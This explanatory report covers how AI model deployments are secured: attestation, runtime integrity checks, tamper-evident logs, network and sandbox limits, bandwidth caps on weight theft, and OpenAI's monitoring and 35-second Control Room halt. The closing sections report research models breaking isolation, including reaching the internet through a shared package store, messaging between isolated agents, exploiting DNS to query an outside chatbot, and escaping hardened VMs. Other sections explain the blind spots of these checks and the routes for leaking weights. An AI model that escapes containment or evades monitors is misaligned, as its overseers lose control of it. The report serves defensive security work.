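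NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* sets out tests for a deployment of this kind. The system must first work normally: the virtual machine attests, the broker releases a test key and the model answers requests. Without this test, a system that refused every request would look secure. The testers then make five changes, and after each one the system must fail closed, meaning it refuses whenever a check fails or cannot finish.

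| Change | What it would mean in the example | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Modified virtual machine image | An insider has added code that copies the weights | The launch measurement does not match |
| GPU outside confidential mode | The host could read the GPU's memory | The GPU's evidence fails |
| Expired certificates or reference data | The verifier might miss a revoked chip | The verifier cannot complete its check |
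| Wrong runtime class | The container starts outside the protected virtual machine | The machine has no valid evidence to send |
| Remote command in the container | An administrator tries to look around inside | The virtual machine refuses the command |

The last test is needed because a measurement alone wouldn't reveal that an approved image lets administrators log in. Such an image would have the right hash, so the broker would release the key to it. NVIDIA's template therefore requires an image with no remote login and no administrator command line.

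The template lets the operator run the key broker either in the same cluster as the model or outside it. If the cloud host is the adversary, the provider should keep the broker somewhere the host does not control, because a host that can edit the broker's policy or reference values can approve its own modified image.

A broker also cannot take back a key it has released. If someone finds a flaw in the approved image, the provider can remove its measurement from the list to stop new machines from getting the key, but machines already running still have the weights in memory.

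### From a measurement to source code

Xie and colleagues write that attestation "proves code identity, not benignity", so a matching measurement doesn't show that the code is harmless. How much the customer can learn about the hashed program depends on what the developer publishes.

Imamura distinguishes three cases. If the source is public and the build is reproducible, the customer can calculate the reference hash itself. If only the compiled program is public, the customer can still calculate the hash and study the program, though compiled code is much harder to read. If the program is secret, the customer has to accept a hash from the developer and learns only that a program with that hash is running.

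In *Dstack*, Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025) describe a framework for confidential containers that includes a key-management service. They publish the service's source code, compile it with a reproducible build and record the approved hashes in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that enforces agreed rules for changes. Each server in the service must attest that it is running an approved version. Without the contract, a developer could pass a one-off review with harmless software and replace it the next day.

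Dstack's key service derives each application's encryption key from the application's code and configuration. In Intel's older SGX system, the key that protects stored data comes from a secret in one particular chip, so no other machine can read the data. With Dstack, the application can move to another machine, for example after someone discovers a flaw in the first one's hardware. However, the key service gives attackers a new target, because its root key unlocks every application's data. Zhou and colleagues offer one version in which every server in the key service has a full copy of the root key, and another that splits the key so that an attacker has to compromise several servers.

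Reading the source is practical only if it is short. AEGIS confines the code that handles private requests to 851 lines and leaves tasks such as billing and account selection outside the protected area. Xie and colleagues planted ten security violations in the code and asked two commercial coding agents to find them. One found eight and the other found all ten. This suggests that customers could have an AI agent do much of the reading, although a real backdoor could be subtler than the planted ones, and an inference server such as vLLM is far longer than 851 lines.

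Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, relies more on publishing software than on rebuilding it. Apple records the measurement of every production release in a public transparency log and publishes the compiled software for researchers to examine. An iPhone encrypts its request so that only particular servers can read it, and it accepts only servers whose attested measurements are in the log. If Apple gave one server special software to spy on a user, it would have to publish that software's measurement, or the user's iPhone would not send requests to that server.

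Apple has released source code for only some of the security-critical parts, so researchers must study much of the system in compiled form. The log makes it hard to change the software secretly, but it does not show what the published software does. Apple also vouches for its own chips, which *OpenPcc* objects to.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* uses "confidential inference" to mean running models on encrypted data that only attested servers can read. The paper gives protecting model weights as one of two main reasons to adopt it.

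The accompanying white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic divides such a system into the inference service, a procedure for delivering the model to it and an environment for building the protected software. It describes two ways to include the chips that run the model. In one, the chip has its own confidential mode, as NVIDIA's recent GPUs do. In the other, the chip has no such mode, and a protected environment on the CPU acts as a bridge to it. The bridge allows more kinds of AI chip to be used, but a chip without attestation cannot supply evidence about itself, so the design has to protect the chip and its connection by other means.

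OpenAI is testing a service of this type, called Private Inference, with a small group of business customers. It presented its plans in September 2026 and announced the test on 25 November, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). Prompts and answers stay encrypted except inside attested hardware, which is meant to keep out even OpenAI's own engineers. The product is in alpha, with a developer preview and no date for general release. OpenAI is still adding the confidential computing capacity that a wider release would need. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), adds that OpenAI has not announced a price.

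If OpenAI cannot read requests, it needs another way to notice misuse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* describes Private Safety Processing, in which an automated system reviews requests and customers control the encrypted storage. The customer receives the full alert, but OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer shares more. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI employee, argues that attestation and confidential computing can improve privacy and safety together. For example, attestation could show a customer or a regulator that the approved safety filter was part of the software that started.

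凤凰网 reports that Anthropic announced a different approach to business data in September 2026, which keeps customers' data in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys, and sends monitoring alerts straight to them. This limits what Anthropic can read in storage, but it does not replace attestation, because a customer who distrusts Anthropic would still want evidence about the machine that processes the request.

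How much OpenAI's customers can check themselves will depend on what OpenAI publishes. If it publishes only reference values, customers can detect a change in the software but must still trust OpenAI about what the software does.

### Adding the model to the evidence

The launch measurement does not cover the 140 GB of weights that the virtual machine reads from disk after launch. A provider could pass every check described so far and still load the 8-bit model. For the evidence to cover the weights, the approved software has to hash the model files as it loads them and add the result.

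The customer could then compare this hash with the root hash that the developer signed, e4d9 in the earlier example. A match would show that the machine loaded the files the developer released. The customer still has to trust or inspect the inference server, because a malicious server could hash the right files and use different ones to generate its answers.

Chantasantitam and colleagues extend this idea from files to operations. Their system, PAL\*M, hashes a task's inputs and outputs inside a protected virtual machine, then binds the hashes and the task's identity to the processor's signed report. They built it with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100, and it added less than 11% to the running time of common operations. For a conversation, the evidence can link a particular model to a particular question and answer. The customer can keep this evidence and show it to an auditor months later, which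 would be useful in a dispute over a payment.

PAL\*M can also cover the conversion to 8 bits. The evidence would show that approved software converted the model with root hash e4d9 into the files the provider now serves. An ordinary provenance statement requires the customer to trust the provider's word, but here the customer would rely on the hardware and the measured conversion program.

Training data needs a different method because it may not fit in protected memory. The host could change records on disk between reads, and training software usually reads them in random order. PAL\*M hashes each record when the software uses it and combines the hashes in a way that does not depend on their order. The final value shows whether training used the expected set of records.

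### Proving a property of a secret model

With PAL\*M, a company can provide evidence of a model's benchmark score without revealing the weights. It runs the benchmark inside the protected machine and produces evidence that links the score to hashes of the model and the benchmark. A developer could simply sign a false score, but to fake this evidence they would have to defeat the hardware or get a dishonest test program accepted.

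Imamura applies the same principle to secret software. The developer sends its source code to two protected programs whose own code is public. One compiles the source and certifies the hash of the source, the hash of the build settings and the measurement of the finished program. The other runs security tests and certifies the same two hashes, the test settings and the results. The customer then attests the live machine in the usual way. If its measurement matches the compiled program and both certificates contain the same two hashes, the customer knows that the running software came from the tested source, without seeing that source.

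Imamura suggests that the tested item could also be a set of model weights, in which case there is nothing to compile and the tests run on the weights directly. The demonstration only used Bandit, a standard tool, to scan Python code for security problems inside an Intel SGX enclave. It shows that the chain of evidence works, but inspecting weights for hidden behaviour is far harder than scanning Python for known mistakes.

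The developer also chooses which certificates to show. It could run fifty tests and present only the three that went well, and all three certificates would be genuine. Imamura therefore advises customers to specify the tests and settings they require.

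## Integrity checks on running software, and logs that reveal tampering

A customer may use a model service for weeks after checking its attestation. In the invoice example, the launch measurement and the hash of the 140 GB of weights record only the state at the time they were computed, so they do not reveal an intruder who later starts a program, writes code into the server's memory or overwrites some of the weights. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. A provider can narrow this gap by checking again while the system runs, and can keep logs that let others work out later what happened.

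### Checking each block as it leaves the disk

dm-verity, a component of the Linux kernel, checks data every time the machine reads it from a read-only disk. In the example given by Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity*, the disk consists of blocks of 4,096 bytes. A tool hashes every block in advance. Each SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so 128 of them fill a block of their own. The tool then hashes those blocks of hashes, and continues until a single root hash is left. For the example's weights, this means about 34 million data blocks and four levels of hashes above them, which take up 1.1 GB, less than 1% of the size of the model.

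When the server reads a block, the kernel hashes it and checks the path up to the root hash. If any hash on the path does not match, the read fails. On such a disk, the insider's Thursday edit to the chat template would fail because the server could not load the file when it restarted on Friday.

The kernel must get the root hash from a trusted source, because nothing else in the scheme shows that the data is authentic. A provider can have the kernel check a signature on the root hash, or put the hash in the kernel's start-up command. If the launch measurement covers that command, the customer's attestation extends to every file on the disk, including the weights.

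Some dm-verity settings weaken this protection. One makes the kernel verify each data block only on the first read, which misses changes made while the machine is running. Another makes the kernel log a corrupted block but still return its data. A customer therefore needs to know both whether dm-verity is on and how the provider configured it.

dm-verity does not check data again once it is in memory. The kernel keeps recently read blocks there, and the server copies the weights to the GPUs, where they may stay for weeks. A change to those copies can go unnoticed until the server loads the model again.

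### Recording files as the machine opens them

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) also works on disks that programs can write to. According to IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts*, it hashes a file when a program first opens it, provided the operator's policy covers that file. It adds the hash to a log and sends it to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or a protected part of the processor that does the same job. The TPM does not store the log. It keeps one register and updates it with each new measurement *m*:

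new value = SHA-256(old value ‖ *m*)

The symbol ‖ means that the TPM joins the two values before hashing them. Software cannot set the register directly, and only a restart clears it. On request, the TPM produces a "quote" by signing the current value together with a random number from the verifier. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log and compares the result with the value in the quote. The two will differ if somebody has deleted or edited a line. Imamura explains that in a confidential virtual machine, IMA can use Intel TDX's runtime registers or a virtual TPM inside the protected machine, and that the cloud host cannot access either.

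IMA can also refuse to open a file that has a bad signature. Its recording mode blocks nothing, so a harmful program will already have started by the time the verifier checks the log.

The policy determines what the log covers. An experiment in *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) used a policy that measured every program and every file read by the administrator's account. Under that policy, an inference server running under an ordinary account could load altered weights without creating a log entry. To log such loads, the provider would have to add the model's folder to the policy.

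IMA does not log the same hash twice. If the provider switches back to an approved version of the server that ran earlier, the log does not change, so it cannot show which version is running now. IMA records a violation when one program opens a file for writing while another is reading it, because the file may no longer match the measured hash.

IMA does not detect changes in memory. In *TPM-Attest*, Gedela and Yaswanth (2026) used IMA and a TPM to check a desktop computer before it could join an online game. When they attacked their own system, it blocked a swapped program file, an edited log, a replayed report and a fake TPM, each in at most 15.3 seconds. But it did not detect when they used a debugger to write into the running game's memory, or when they placed new code in an empty region of memory. An intruder could use the same methods on an inference server.

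IMA is also part of the kernel. *PDRIMA* (2025), a design for measuring software on ARM chips, points out that IMA and its many extensions depend on a correct kernel. An attacker who takes over the kernel can stop IMA from recording evidence of the attack.

### Asking for a new quote every few seconds

Keylime, an open-source system that began at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, uses IMA's log to monitor a server continuously. A program on the server sends the log and a TPM quote to a verifier on another machine, which compares the log's entries with a list of approved files. By default, the verifier requests this evidence every two seconds, according to the Keylime manual (2026). In the 2019 experiment, Keylime detected a violation in under a second. It then revoked the key that the server used to communicate with neighbouring machines, which cut the server off from them about three seconds after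 the violation.

In an experimental version, the server sends its evidence unprompted. The manual lists a default interval of 60 seconds, but by default the verifier marks a server as failed after 10 seconds without evidence, so an operator has to change one of the two values.

Taking quotes more often only shortens the delay between a log entry and an alarm. It doesn't help detect code injected into memory, which never produces an entry. The TPM also limits how often quotes can be taken. On Gedela and Yaswanth's computer, it took 2.1 seconds to produce one.

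Excluding locations from integrity checks creates further blind spots. Keylime's *Run-time Integrity Monitoring* gives the temporary folder /tmp as an example of a location to exclude, but intruders can often write to it. Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois, told Linux developers in February 2025 that IMA's log may not record everything that ran, partly because policies skip whole folders and file systems. Operators have a reason to add exclusions because legitimate changes also trigger alarms. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites experiments by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected operating system updates made Keylime's checks fail. Ruffin and colleagues also found five weaknesses that let attackers avoid detection.

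The verifier also needs careful setup. Keylime's default policy for the boot log is "accept-all", even though the IMA log is only as reliable as the kernel that the machine booted. CIRCL's *CVE-2023-3674* (2023) describes a fault in a version of the verifier, which logged an error when a quote had an invalid signature but did not mark the machine as untrusted.

On a rented machine, the TPM is often a program that the cloud company runs. Keylime's *Attestation Security* warns that virtual TPMs have no certification programme, so the customer usually has to trust the cloud company that one works correctly. Running the virtual TPM inside an attested TEE would reduce that dependence, but Keylime does not yet specifically support TEEs.

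### Hashing the weights again

A provider can detect altered weights in memory by rehashing them at intervals. It usually cannot compare the result with the developer's signed hash, because the server splits the weights across GPUs and may rearrange or convert them. Instead, the provider has to record a reference hash right after a clean load.

At an assumed speed of 2 GB per second, hashing all 140 GB of weights takes 70 seconds. If the provider does this once an hour, altered weights can produce answers for about an hour before a check detects them. An attacker who knows the timetable could restore the original weights before each check, so the provider should vary the timing.

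Hashing a random 1% of the weights every minute takes less computation. This would expose a switch to the 8-bit model at the first check, because almost every block would differ. A change to one small block would go undetected for 100 minutes on average, with a 5% chance of going undetected for more than five hours.

As with hashing at load time, a compromised server could hash a clean copy of the weights instead of the ones it is using. The hashing program therefore has to run where an intruder cannot alter the program or the data it reads. If the customer does not trust the provider, attestation has to cover the hashing program too.

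The table applies these checks to four changes in the invoice service, assuming quotes every two seconds and a full re-hash every hour.

| Change | dm-verity | IMA with Keylime | Re-hashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited chat template on disk | The next read from disk fails | Alarm seconds after the server opens it, if the policy covers it | Missed |
| Intruder's own program | Missed if it starts from another disk | Alarm within seconds, unless the policy excludes its folder | Missed |
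| Code written into the running server | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Weights altered in GPU memory | Missed | Missed | Found within about an hour |

None of these checks catches code written into the running server. The provider can make this attack harder, for example by restricting debuggers. It can also restart the machine every day from a measured image, which removes code that exists only in memory, though the intruder may break in again.

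### Hash chains and Merkle trees

The TPM's register is an example of a hash chain, in which each hash covers both a new entry and the previous hash. A provider can protect the log of an agent's actions in the same way. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| Entry | Hash of the entry and the previous hash |
|---|---|
| 1. Agent reads invoice 17 | 8c2d |
| 2. Agent requests 4,000 euros for supplier A | 41fe |
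| 3. Manager approves the payment | b09a |
| 4. Payment service confirms it | 7d35 |

If the provider later changes "supplier A" to "supplier B", the second, third and fourth hashes all change. The provider can quickly recalculate the whole chain, so, as with Oswal and Cadeddu's signed log, only a customer who kept an earlier value, here 7d35, can prove the change.

*Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a similar hash chain for models that keep learning while in service. Each hash covers the current weights, the previous hash and a hash of the latest training data. In a demonstration with ten updates, a tiny change to the third set of weights changed all eight hashes from that point on.

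To show that an early entry belongs to a hash chain of a million entries, the provider must supply the rest of the chain, and the customer must recalculate nearly a million hashes. A Merkle tree avoids this slow check by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing pairs of those hashes, until one root hash remains. dm-verity uses such a tree with 128 branches at each node instead of two.

To prove that entry C is in a log of eight entries, A to H, the provider sends an inclusion proof of three hashes: the hash of D, the combined hash of A and B, and the combined hash of E to H. The customer hashes C and combines the result with each of these in that order. If the final hash equals the root, C is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs 20 hashes (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

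A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose it had six entries yesterday, A to F, and has eight today, A to H. The provider sends three combined hashes, one for A to D, one for E and F, and one for G and H. The customer recalculates yesterday's root from the first two and today's root from all three. If both match, the first six entries are unchanged and in the same order. This proof needs at most 21 hashes for a log of a million entries.

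Small design mistakes can undo these guarantees. Some simple trees repeat the last entry when the number of entries is odd, so the logs A, B, C and A, B, C, C have the same root. Gedela and Yaswanth prevent this by including each entry's position in its hash.

### Why a log needs witnesses

Each kind of proof is checked against a particular root, and a dishonest provider can maintain more than one log, each with its own root. It could show the customer a log with a payment to supplier A and an auditor a log with a payment to supplier B. Each log would grow consistently and every proof would be valid, so the customer and the auditor would discover the deception only if they compared roots.

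Independent witnesses make that comparison routine. A witness stores the last root it saw from the log. When the provider publishes a new root, the witness requests a consistency proof and signs the root only if the proof is valid. Suppose customers accept a root only when three of five named witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting logs would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. If customers require four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to sign both.

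The provider can still rewrite entries that no signed root covers yet. If it publishes a root every hour, it has up to an hour to change an entry. Some providers may have no outside log. Keylime's setting for the address of a transparency log, for example, is empty by default.

### Unaltered, complete and true

Witnesses usually see only roots and proofs, so they can confirm that nobody altered the entries but not that the log is complete or true. If the agent makes a payment and the provider never logs it, every proof will still verify.

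A log is complete only if every action is tied to an entry. For example, the payment service could refuse any payment that arrives without proof of a log entry. A weaker method is to compare the provider's log with an independent record, such as the bank statement. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log*, IMA writes each entry before it updates the TPM, so the log may briefly contain an extra entry but never lacks one that the TPM has recorded. This safeguard against gaps does not cover files that the policy excludes.

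Nagaraj suggests logging an entry only when a model's behaviour has drifted by a set amount. In a 500-step simulation, a fast-learning model produced 128 entries, a slow-learning one 29 and an unchanging one none. But a firm that hides every update also produces no entries, so an outsider who sees an empty log has to test the model itself to find out whether it has changed.

Whether log entries are true depends on who writes them. Keylime explains that a TPM does not ensure that entries describe what happened, and that any program on the machine can add entries. In the invoice example, a faulty or dishonest program could write "manager approves the payment" when no manager had approved it, and the hash chain would preserve the false entry. The customer would have better evidence if the manager signed the approval with a personal key and the payment service signed its confirmation. To forge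 the full record, the provider would then need each party's key or help.

### Tying an agent's action to the machine

An agent's own software writes most of the log entries about it. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares such a log to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew, and proposes adding something more like a sealed flight recorder. The software first makes a signed record of the action, who authorised it and its outcome. It then hashes the outcome together with a random number from the party that will judge the evidence, and requests a quote from the TPM that includes this hash. The quote also covers a register containing the model's measurement, so it links the outcome to a particular machine state.

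Sokolov tested the design on four cases. A correct state with a fresh number passed. When the model's measurement differed, the signature was valid but the register did not match, and the verifier labelled the evidence "contested". It labelled a replayed quote "expired". It also rejected a forged outcome attached to a genuine quote.

The reviewer gets separate verdicts on the authorisation and on the machine. A payment can therefore be authorised but still contested, for example when a manager approved it but the machine was not running the model the provider claimed. An ordinary action log would make that payment look normal.

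The test used a software imitation of a TPM and a made-up value in place of a real model's hash. It shows that the parts work together, but not how well the design would resist an attacker on real hardware. PAL\*M, described earlier, has already linked models to their answers on real Intel and NVIDIA chips. Sokolov adds the record of who authorised the action.

The TPM signs whatever hash the software gives it, so the quote does not prove that the outcome is true. If an intruder has written code into the running agent, the registers still contain the good measurements and a false outcome passes verification. A reviewer usually can't check the outcome by running the model again, because most services choose words partly at random. Producing a quote for each action would also add about two seconds per action with a TPM as slow as the one in Gedela and Yaswanth's computer. A provider could instead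 cover many actions with one quote by putting the root of a Merkle tree in it.

### Reporting one model and serving another

Nagaraj examines the case where the firm itself is the adversary, for models that keep learning in fields such as lending and insurance. Reporting a change to such a model can mean stopping it for a review, so the firm has a motive to make changes without reporting them. A provider that advertises a 16-bit model and serves an 8-bit one has a similar motive.

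Such a firm could report nothing. It could also report the hash of a compliant decoy while a different model answers customers, or run the reported model alongside a hidden one and blend their answers. A hash chain would not reveal either deception, since the firm would be accurately recording the wrong model.

One defence is to question the model. The validator keeps a secret set of test inputs and knows what probabilities the approved model gives to each possible answer. It then measures how far the served model's probabilities differ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

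D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

p(y) is the approved model's probability for answer y, and q(y) is the served model's. If the approved model would accept an invoice with 90% probability and the served model with 80%, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037. If the models are identical, the divergence is zero. The validator adds up the divergences over all the test inputs and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. In Nagaraj's simulation, 40 test inputs were enough to detect all five sizes of hidden update.

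The inputs must stay secret, because a firm that knew them could train the hidden model to give the expected answers to those inputs alone. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which a customer who receives only text would have to estimate by asking each question many times.

The other defence uses hardware. A key inside a TEE signs every answer together with the hash of the model that produced it, so a hidden model outside the TEE cannot produce valid signatures, and the hash of one inside it appears in the evidence. Nagaraj's proof assumes that the TEE is sound, that validators reject unsigned answers, and that the firm does not alter answers after they leave the TEE. Test questions can catch a firm that does alter them, so the paper recommends using both defences.

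Some ways of hiding updates are harder to counter. A firm can add random noise to the learning process to disguise a deliberate drift, and doubling the noise quadruples the time needed to detect the drift. Nagaraj tried a statistic meant to separate drift from noise, but with 1,000 samples it came to 25.3 whether or not there was any drift, so it could not distinguish the two.

The paper also proves that testing will always miss some changes to the weights, because a small enough change alters the test answers by less than the validator can measure. The proof does not establish how large these missed changes can be, and they may be too small to matter. A more serious worry for the invoice customer is a change that affects only questions outside the test set, such as one that makes the model approve anything from a particular supplier.

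Nagaraj therefore recommends inspecting the weights directly from time to time. The longest safe interval between inspections is the largest hidden change the validator will tolerate divided by the fastest rate at which the firm could make it. If the limit is 6 units and the hidden drift could reach 2 units a month, the validator should inspect at least every three months. But the paper gives no way to estimate that rate. Nagaraj ran the simulations on a model with only 24 parameters, using attacks designed for the paper, and did not study a real firm.

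The invoice service is an easier case because its model is not supposed to learn. Any change in the hash of the weights is a violation, so the validator needs no threshold for acceptable drift.

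## Limits on what can enter and leave a deployed system

Boundary controls restrict what a system can do without establishing what is running, so they apply equally to a 16-bit or 8-bit model and to a confused agent or an intruder. A cap on payments, for example, would limit the damage from a model that tends to approve every invoice from one supplier. Signatures, attestation and hashing would not reveal that flaw if it was already in the model when the developer signed it.

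### Network, proxy and sandbox

Network segmentation divides a company's machines into groups and allows only listed connections between them. In NVIDIA's deployment template, for example, a protected model server accepts encrypted web traffic only from an approved gateway. It can open connections only to the key broker, the registry that stores its container image, and NVIDIA's source of certificates and reference values. An intruder on that server could not connect directly to the company's other databases or to a computer the intruder controls.

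Services that several groups share can undo this separation. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), research models at OpenAI used an internal store of software packages in July 2026 to get online and to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company removed potentially vulnerable shared services and redesigned its network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet.

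The invoice agent needs to connect to more destinations than a bare model server does. The provider can block all outbound traffic by default and let the agent connect only through a proxy, a server that makes connections on its behalf. The proxy checks each destination against a list of permitted sites, logs the request and the number of bytes, and then connects or refuses. A list of forbidden sites would be weaker because it would miss a site that an attacker had just registered.

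Encryption hides the contents of a connection from the proxy. The provider can have the proxy decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, but then whoever runs the proxy can read the invoices. Without decryption, the log records only where data went and how much was sent. If the agent is allowed to use a file-sharing site, a hijacked agent could upload invoices to the attacker's account there, and the upload would look ordinary in the log.

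Name lookups also need limits because they can leak data. Before a computer connects to a site, it looks up the site's numeric address through the domain name system (DNS), and the query can reach a server that the site's owner runs. An agent that looks up "supplier-a-4000.attacker.example" reveals a supplier and an amount to the attacker, even if the proxy then refuses the connection. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent exploited a gap in DNS controls to send questions to an outside chatbot. The provider can close this route by answering lookups only for permitted sites.

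Agents also write and run code, for example to add up a column of figures. A sandbox runs that code with few permissions and isolates it from the rest of the machine. An ordinary container is a fairly weak sandbox because it shares the host's kernel, so code that exploits a kernel flaw can get out. OpenAI's older post *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes using gVisor, which adds isolation to containers, for some higher-risk tasks. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel must still get past the hypervisor.

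Since August 2026, OpenAI has required stronger sandboxes for code that a model writes and for software that a model's output could compromise. In the invoice example, the second category would include a program that turns the agent's reports into PDF files. The program runs none of the agent's code, but a specially crafted report might exploit a bug in it.

### Credentials, tool gateways and approval

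Some of the agent's connections have to stay open, so the provider must also limit what the agent can do with them. An ordinary key for the payment service works for any payment until someone revokes it. A narrow, short-lived credential might allow only one payment to supplier A, of up to 4,000 euros, within the next five minutes, so it would be useless to a thief who found it in a log the next day. OpenAI has applied the same principle to its own research systems by reducing standing privileges, which are permissions that people or programs hold even when they don't need them.

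Instead of holding the credential itself, the agent can send its request to a tool gateway, a program between the agent and its tools. The gateway rejects unknown tools and badly formed requests, checks that the bank account matches the one in the customer's supplier file, then adds the credential and forwards the payment. Instructions planted in an invoice might cause the model to request a payment to a new account, but the gateway would reject it, provided the agent cannot edit the supplier file. The gateway would not detect a real supplier charging 3,900 euros for work worth 2,000.

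Some limits depend on a judgement about content. Anthropic uses classifiers, models trained to sort text into categories, to monitor its models' inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of harmful information. OpenAI generally requires employees who use Codex, its coding agent, to turn on Auto-Review, which assesses potentially risky actions and refers them back to the user. Such judgements can catch things that a list of addresses would miss, but they can also be wrong.

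A company can require two people to agree to the most sensitive actions. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* lists two-party authorization for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls. Under this rule, one bribed employee or one stolen account is not enough to reach the weights, though the rule is weaker if the second person approves requests out of habit. Another listed control lets only approved programs run on staff computers.

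### How long 140 GB takes to leave

Suppose again that the provider has trained the example's open model further and wants to keep the new weights secret. An intruder on the server has to send 140 GB out. With *S* as the size in bytes and *r* as the speed in bits per second, the time this takes is:

t = 8S / r

Transferring 1.12 trillion bits of model weights out of a system takes about 19 minutes at 1 gigabit per second and about 13 days at 1 megabit per second. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold its weights.

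A bandwidth cap slows the theft of model weights, which gives the provider time to detect it, but a thief can still copy the whole model eventually if nobody is watching. If the provider takes an hour to notice the transfer and cut the connection, a thief with 1 gigabit per second could have copied the whole model three times. At 1 megabit per second, the thief would have 450 MB, about 0.3% of the weights, which is too little to use as a working model.

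A cap of 1 megabit per second is practical for some services because text takes up little bandwidth. At about four bytes per token, the cap allows roughly 31,000 tokens per second, not counting the extra data that network formats add. A service that has millions of users or sends images needs far more bandwidth.

The thief can also reduce the amount to send.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
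|---|---|---|---|
| The 70-billion-weight model at 16 bits | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 13 days |
| The same model at 8 bits | 70 GB | 9 minutes | 6.5 days |
| The same model at 4 bits | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 3.2 days |
| A model of 8 billion weights at 4 bits | 4 GB | 32 seconds | 9 hours |
| An adapter (assumed size) | 400 MB | 3 seconds | 53 minutes |
| One scanned invoice (assumed size) | 100 KB | Under a millisecond | 0.8 seconds |

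Rounding the weights to 4 bits reduces the model's quality somewhat, but a thief may accept that. Some training methods store the provider's changes in a small separate file called an adapter. This is a particular problem for this provider because the original model is public, so the thief needs only the changes. A bandwidth cap does almost nothing to protect invoices or passwords, so for those the provider has to rely on limiting where the system can send data.

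At a tenth of the permitted speed, a thief could copy out the full model in about 130 days, and the traffic may look normal on any given day. The thief could also hide pieces of the weights in the service's answers, which have to go out anyway. To notice this, the provider would need to add up traffic over months and compare it with the volume its logged answers should produce. The cap must also cover all exits together, because ten machines with separate caps of 1 megabit per second could release the 140 GB in 31 hours. Because the cap limits only network traffic, it does not stop someone from carrying out a disk.

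Whether these controls are enough depends on the attacker. In 2024 the research organisation RAND defined five security levels for model weights by the strongest attacker a system could probably stop. Level 1 covers attacks by amateurs, level 3 covers attacks by criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 covers top-priority operations by the most capable states.

AI companies have since written their own standards. Anthropic introduced the bandwidth controls for its ASL-3 standard, which covers attacks by criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The standard excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state, according to the policy text quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes the company's practices for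 models that the EU's AI Act covers. The measures include encrypting unreleased weights, requiring several people to approve sensitive actions and running models in sandboxes with restricted outbound traffic, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

### Offline training and the 35-second halt

The most detailed published account of boundaries around a model covers OpenAI's research systems. The company rebuilt them after the July break-out. After the DNS incident, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the new arrangements.

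OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection. 日本時事新聞 describes three layers of isolation: a sandbox that limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine that separates the job from the computer underneath, and a network and cloud boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI does not yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm by itself, and a model still in training may not have finished its safety training.

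Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually test this containment by trying to get online or break through a boundary. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, lists their findings, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. These findings are good evidence that the tests are demanding, but weaker evidence that the repaired boundaries will hold, because a more capable model might find a route the testers missed.

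OpenAI monitors all output from frontier models in research. The company said in August that detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases on for slower, more thorough automated investigation. OpenAI estimated that this adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the monitored output. If the system detects that a model has reached the internet, it automatically stops the job and alerts the security team.

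The stop goes through a central system called Control Room, which 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes:

1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to stop.
2. Control Room marks the job as terminated.
3. When the job next asks the model for output, the inference engine checks whether it still has permission.
4. The engine finds the mark and refuses.

The halt takes up to 35 seconds because the engine temporarily stores recent permissions and may rely on an old one until it expires. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay. The check happens in the shared inference system, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engine refuses all requests from the jobs Control Room covers. Those jobs include all frontier research, and OpenAI is extending Control Room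 to other research.

The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order, so they exclude the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that, in the September incident, an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query. The automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Refusing further output does not by itself end a script that the agent has already started, so the sandbox still has to contain that script.

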